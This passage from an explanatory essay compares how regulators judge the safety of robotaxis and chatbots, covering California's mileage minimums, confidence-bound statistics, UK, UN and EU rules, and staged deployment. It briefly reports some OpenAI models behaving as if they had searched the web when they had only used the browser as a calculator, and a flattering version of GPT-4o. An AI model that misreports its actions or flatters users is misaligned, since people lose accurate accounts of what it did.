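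For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation worked about as well overall as simply assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more useful when those rates changed, which is when a company most needs a warning.

The simulation also badly underestimated one behavior, in which some models used a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for the answer. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate in actual use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers trace most of the error to differences between the simulated software and the real product, and have since fixed what they think was the main one. Agents are even harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on real files and websites could cause the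 harm that the test is meant to prevent, so OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the tools the agent uses.

Outsiders without access to OpenAI's private conversations can make forecasts from WildChat, a set of older public conversations. These forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts are still accurate enough for an independent researcher to notice if a company's published failure rate is far too low.

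Even a large simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as in accelerated driving tests. Good logs help a company do this because they record how often each kind of conversation occurs, but they can't show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had.

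## How much evidence do regulators require?

A new robotaxi company needs permission to drive before it can build a record like Waymo's, so regulators have to decide on much less evidence and then monitor how the vehicles perform. California's April 2026 rules set a minimum number of test miles and require companies to argue in writing that their vehicles are safe. The rules also ended disengagement reports.

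### California's permits

Before a company drives on California's public roads, it must test its vehicles under controlled conditions that simulate the intended operating conditions "as closely as practicable", in the words of California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026). It can then apply for a permit to test with a safety driver, later for one to test with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally for one to deploy driverless vehicles commercially. The adopted regulations set these minimum distances on public roads:

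| To apply for | Light vehicles | Heavy vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 500,000 miles with a safety driver |
| Driverless deployment | Another 50,000 miles, driverless | Another 500,000 miles, driverless |

Heavy vehicles, mostly trucks, are those rated at 10,001 pounds or more. Their makers can drive up to 400,000 of each required 500,000 miles in other states. Slow shuttles with a top speed of 20 to 25 mph need only 10,000 miles per stage. According to the California DMV, the maker of an ordinary car needs another 25,000 miles with a safety driver to expand a driverless testing permit, for instance to a new area or type of road.

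Companies must drive these miles "throughout" the intended operating conditions, so they can't qualify for downtown San Francisco on suburban roads alone. But the mileage clauses contain no rule for dividing the distance among those conditions. A company could drive 49,000 miles on easy streets and 1,000 on the hardest ones, and learn very little about the latter.

### What 50,000 miles can show

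Suppose a company's cars complete their 50,000 driverless miles without a police-reportable crash. By the rule of three, the upper 95% confidence bound is 3/0.05, or 60 crashes per million miles. That is about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 that Teoh and colleagues calculated. The table shows how likely safer and less safe cars would be to finish without such a crash, and what a 500,000-mile minimum would show.

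| Crash rate of the cars | No crash in 50,000 miles | No crash in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the human rate | 95% | 60% |
| The human rate | 82% | 13% |
| Twice the human rate | 67% | 2% |
| Ten times the human rate | 13% | practically 0% |

The minimum therefore screens out only very bad systems. Cars that crash once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly crash at least once in 50,000, but cars twice as dangerous as human drivers would usually get through. The distance is far too short to measure the risk of fatal crashes. Even cars with 100 times the human rate of fatal crashes would have about a 90% chance of finishing without one. The miles with a safety driver are even weaker evidence, because the driver can prevent crashes.

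An applicant for driverless testing must report its mileage, along with its crashes, system failures and hard braking over the previous year, but the mileage requirement does not limit how many of these incidents it can have. Ten cars averaging 25 mph for eight hours a day would cover the required 50,000 miles in 25 days.

The California DMV based the 50,000-mile requirement on test data from earlier applicants it had approved, and the 500,000-mile requirement on truck testing elsewhere, since trucks generally travel faster and farther (*Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). It considers these distances enough experience for a company to apply, but says it will judge each application as a whole rather than on mileage alone.

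The distance earlier applicants happened to drive is a reasonable guide to what companies can manage, but it doesn't show that 50,000 miles will expose a dangerous car. Suppose an official thinks a company's cars are equally likely to have a quarter of the human crash rate or four times it. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash should raise her confidence in the lower rate from 50% to only 68%, so she needs other evidence to be more confident than that.

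### The argument a company has to make

Much of that evidence has to come from the safety case. The California DMV requires a "comprehensive description" of it that covers what happens when a part breaks, whether the vehicle behaves safely when nothing is broken, risks particular to AI, cybersecurity, and daily operations. The description must also address 14 more specific elements, such as the operating conditions, maintenance, remote assistance, and the company's response to crashes, or explain why any of them does not apply.

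A safety case can include evidence that road miles can't provide. Suppose a car loses its remote connection once every 10,000 miles, and the company claims that it then always stops safely. A test of 50,000 miles would include about five lost connections. If the car handled all five, its chance of mishandling the next could be as high as 45%. If engineers instead staged 300 disconnections without a failure, the upper bound on that chance would be 1%. Since the car loses its connection 100 times per million miles, that would limit dangerous failures from this cause to about one per million miles, provided the staged disconnections resembled real ones.

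But the argument covers only the hazards the company thought of, and the California DMV receives a description of the evidence, not the evidence. The DMV explains that the full evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous", and that it didn't prescribe a single safety standard because none covers the whole subject. Both points are fair. The department can bring in outside experts and ask for more information. But although an expert who reads only a description can spot a missing hazard, they can't check whether the 300 disconnections went as the company reported.

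Before it allows deployment, the DMV must be satisfied that the system does not pose an "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules never define that phrase. The DMV can therefore weigh all the evidence together, but neither companies nor the public can know in advance what failure rate would be too high.

### After the permit

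The rules give the DMV more ways to act once vehicles are on the road. Police can now issue a notice when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the department can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives. Officials can therefore respond to a specific weakness without stopping the whole service, for example by banning a company's cars from freeways but not from city streets.

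Software updates are a gap in this system, because a company can meet the mileage requirement with one version and carry passengers with another. The DMV's list of changes that need a modified driverless testing permit includes new areas, road types and vehicle models, but not ordinary software releases. Yet Waymo traced its school-bus fault to a software release. The DMV had also proposed that companies report any material change to their safety case within ten business days, but dropped this after companies objected that "material" was unclear and the paperwork burdensome. It now gets an updated description only when a company submits an application or the DMV asks for one.

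The rules may change again. Inside Global Tech reports that the California Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, have vowed to take legal action, and that some state and federal politicians have promised to overturn the rules.

### Comparisons, tests and audits

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard based on human drivers instead of a required mileage. Ministers must write a statement of safety principles, designed so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". They must also monitor how the vehicles perform and publish regular reports. The government planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for small driverless taxi and bus pilots from spring 2026.

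The British standard compares self-driving cars with careful and competent drivers, which addresses the objection that the average driver is too low a bar. However, the crash rate of careful and competent drivers is hard to calculate. If these drivers crashed half as often as the average American driver, self-driving cars would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without a crash to show that they were no worse. That is 30 times the minimum mileage California requires for driverless cars.

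The United Nations runs a forum that writes vehicle regulations for many countries, including Britain, Japan and the members of the European Union. One of its working groups approved a draft regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. The draft combines a safety case with audits, track tests, road tests and in-service monitoring. Each can find problems that the others miss.

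Track tests can create dangerous situations on demand. An existing UN regulation on automated lane keeping, number 157, specifies when a car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in ahead of it. Let v be the difference in speed in metres per second. If the other vehicle has been visibly moving across for at least 0.72 seconds, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

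v/12 + 0.35 seconds

The rule allows 0.35 seconds to react, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared. At a speed difference of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car must avoid a collision if the gap is longer than about 12 metres. The rule gives a clear pass or fail for one manoeuvre, but not a failure rate for driving in general.

Tests on real roads show whether a car copes with ordinary, unstaged traffic, but they are brief. An inspector who rides for 200 miles has a 2% chance of seeing a failure that happens once every 10,000 miles. This puts her in much the same position as a robotaxi passenger, although she knows better what to look for.

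Auditors examine how the company works, including how engineers decide that a fault is fixed, who can stop a release, and what happened after the last serious incident. This can reveal the causes of failures that no test has produced, but a company with excellent procedures can still build a car that drives badly. Monitoring in service measures how the car actually drives, but by then the public is exposed to any faults the earlier checks missed.

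The EU comes closest to a numerical limit. Its 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a manufacturer can justify a different one. A fleet would have to drive 30 million hours without a death to demonstrate that rate from driving data alone, which would take 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. Waymo's 271 million miles amount to only about 11 million hours at 25 mph. A manufacturer therefore has to support such a figure mainly with arguments and simulations before its cars go on sale.

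### Rules for chatbots

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a permit to release a general-purpose AI model, the kind behind a chatbot. Since August 2025, however, companies with the most powerful models have had to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce any serious risks they find. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A model above that threshold may be more or less reliable than one below it.

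These companies must also report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act sets deadlines for a first report, such as two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days for a death. These reports can reveal that a kind of failure exists, but regulators can't calculate a failure rate from them without knowing how much people used the model. Many harmful answers will never be reported, because the user doesn't recognise them or connect them with the harm.

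The Act is stricter about AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. Their makers must test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the purpose, but each maker chooses its own thresholds. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses like this. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline would usually fall outside these stricter rules.

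In the United States, NIST's work on testing language models is voluntary guidance. Its distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy still matters for any future rule, because the two need different amounts of evidence. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions, and a model always gets the same 160 right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, however often testers repeat the run. If the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, the 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy on that larger set, is about 74% to 85%. Using four times as many questions would halve the width of this interval, but repeating the same questions wouldn't narrow it.

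The calculation doesn't apply if the benchmark isn't a representative sample. A model could score 80% on a set of law exams and do much worse on the disputes people bring to it. A regulator who wants to know how often a chatbot will mislead tenants needs a sample of tenants' questions. Adding more exam questions would only give her a more precise estimate of how well it does on exams.

Princeton researchers say NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests treats the number of attempts per question mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also note that aircraft systems must meet reliability targets before entering service, and suggest that similar thresholds could guide decisions about deploying AI.

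None of these rules combines a maximum failure rate with a required amount of testing and a level of confidence. California sets a minimum mileage but no maximum rate, the EU's vehicle regulation suggests a rate but no mileage, and the AI Act leaves the thresholds to companies. This is understandable for very rare failures, because regulators couldn't enforce a limit with any affordable test, but they could enforce limits on common ones. For example, a regulator could check whether a chatbot gets fewer than 1% of voting questions wrong by asking it 300 representative questions if it makes no errors, or more if it makes a few. The regulator would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly so that companies couldn't train their models on the answers.

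### Deploying before reliability is proved

The case for early deployment is strongest when a system turns out to be safer than people. If regulators had kept Waymo's cars off the road until they were proven safe, and people had driven the same miles, there would have been about 840 more injury crashes, by Waymo's estimate. The driving record that now supports the cars' safety would not exist either.

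But regulators did not know this when they first let Waymo drive, and they let other companies drive too. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise had driven millions of driverless miles by then, far more than California's present minimum. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later. Cruise later admitted that it had filed a report with federal regulators that left out the dragging.

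Passengers can decide whether a robotaxi is worth the risk, but people walking or cycling nearby can't. They haven't agreed to the risks of human drivers either, so their lack of consent isn't enough reason to delay robotaxis. But it does mean that a regulator should count their injuries in full and shouldn't treat a passenger's willingness to ride as consent from everyone else on the street.

Staged deployment is a compromise in which regulators let a few vehicles drive, count the failures, and allow more vehicles only if the count is low enough. Suppose regulators think there is a 70% chance that a company's cars crash half as often as people, and a 30% chance that they crash twice as often. The company wants to replace 10 million miles of human driving, in which people would average about 41 crashes.

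| Decision | Crashes prevented, on average |
|---|---|
| Refuse permission | 0 |
| Allow all 10 million miles at once | 2 |
| Allow 50,000 miles, then the rest if there is no crash | 5 |
| Allow 1 million miles, then the rest if there are at most four crashes | 11 |

The million-mile stage does best because the safer cars would have a 94% chance of passing it and the more dangerous ones only 9%. If the cars are dangerous, staging also cuts the average number of extra crashes from 41 to about seven. The 50,000-mile stage is better than no stage, but the dangerous cars would still pass it two times in three.

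On these numbers, staged deployment is better than either refusing deployment or allowing it all at once. California would get more of the benefit if it added stages after the first permit, allowed larger fleets only after, say, 1 million and 10 million miles, and published the acceptable number of crashes in advance. The DMV already has the power to limit fleet size.

Staging doesn't work as well for deaths. Cars with twice the human rate of fatal crashes would have a 96% chance of driving the first million miles without one. Officials would have to rely on injuries and other serious events, and accept that a car can do well on those and still have a rare, deadly fault. Even after the fleet has passed every stage, an update can introduce a fault in all the cars at once, unless the company releases updates gradually too.

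A chatbot company can stage a release much faster, because a small share of its users may receive millions of answers in a day. But someone has to recognise the failures. OpenAI's trial of its flattering version of GPT-4o didn't help with this, because it measured whether people liked the answers. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful, a trial of 10 million answers would contain about 100 harmful ones, but reviewers who read a random 10,000 would have only about a 10% chance of seeing any.

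Staged release also depends on the company being able to withdraw the system. A robotaxi company can recall its cars, and OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o within days. But a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't take them back. So before the weights are published, regulators need the evidence they would otherwise collect during a limited release.
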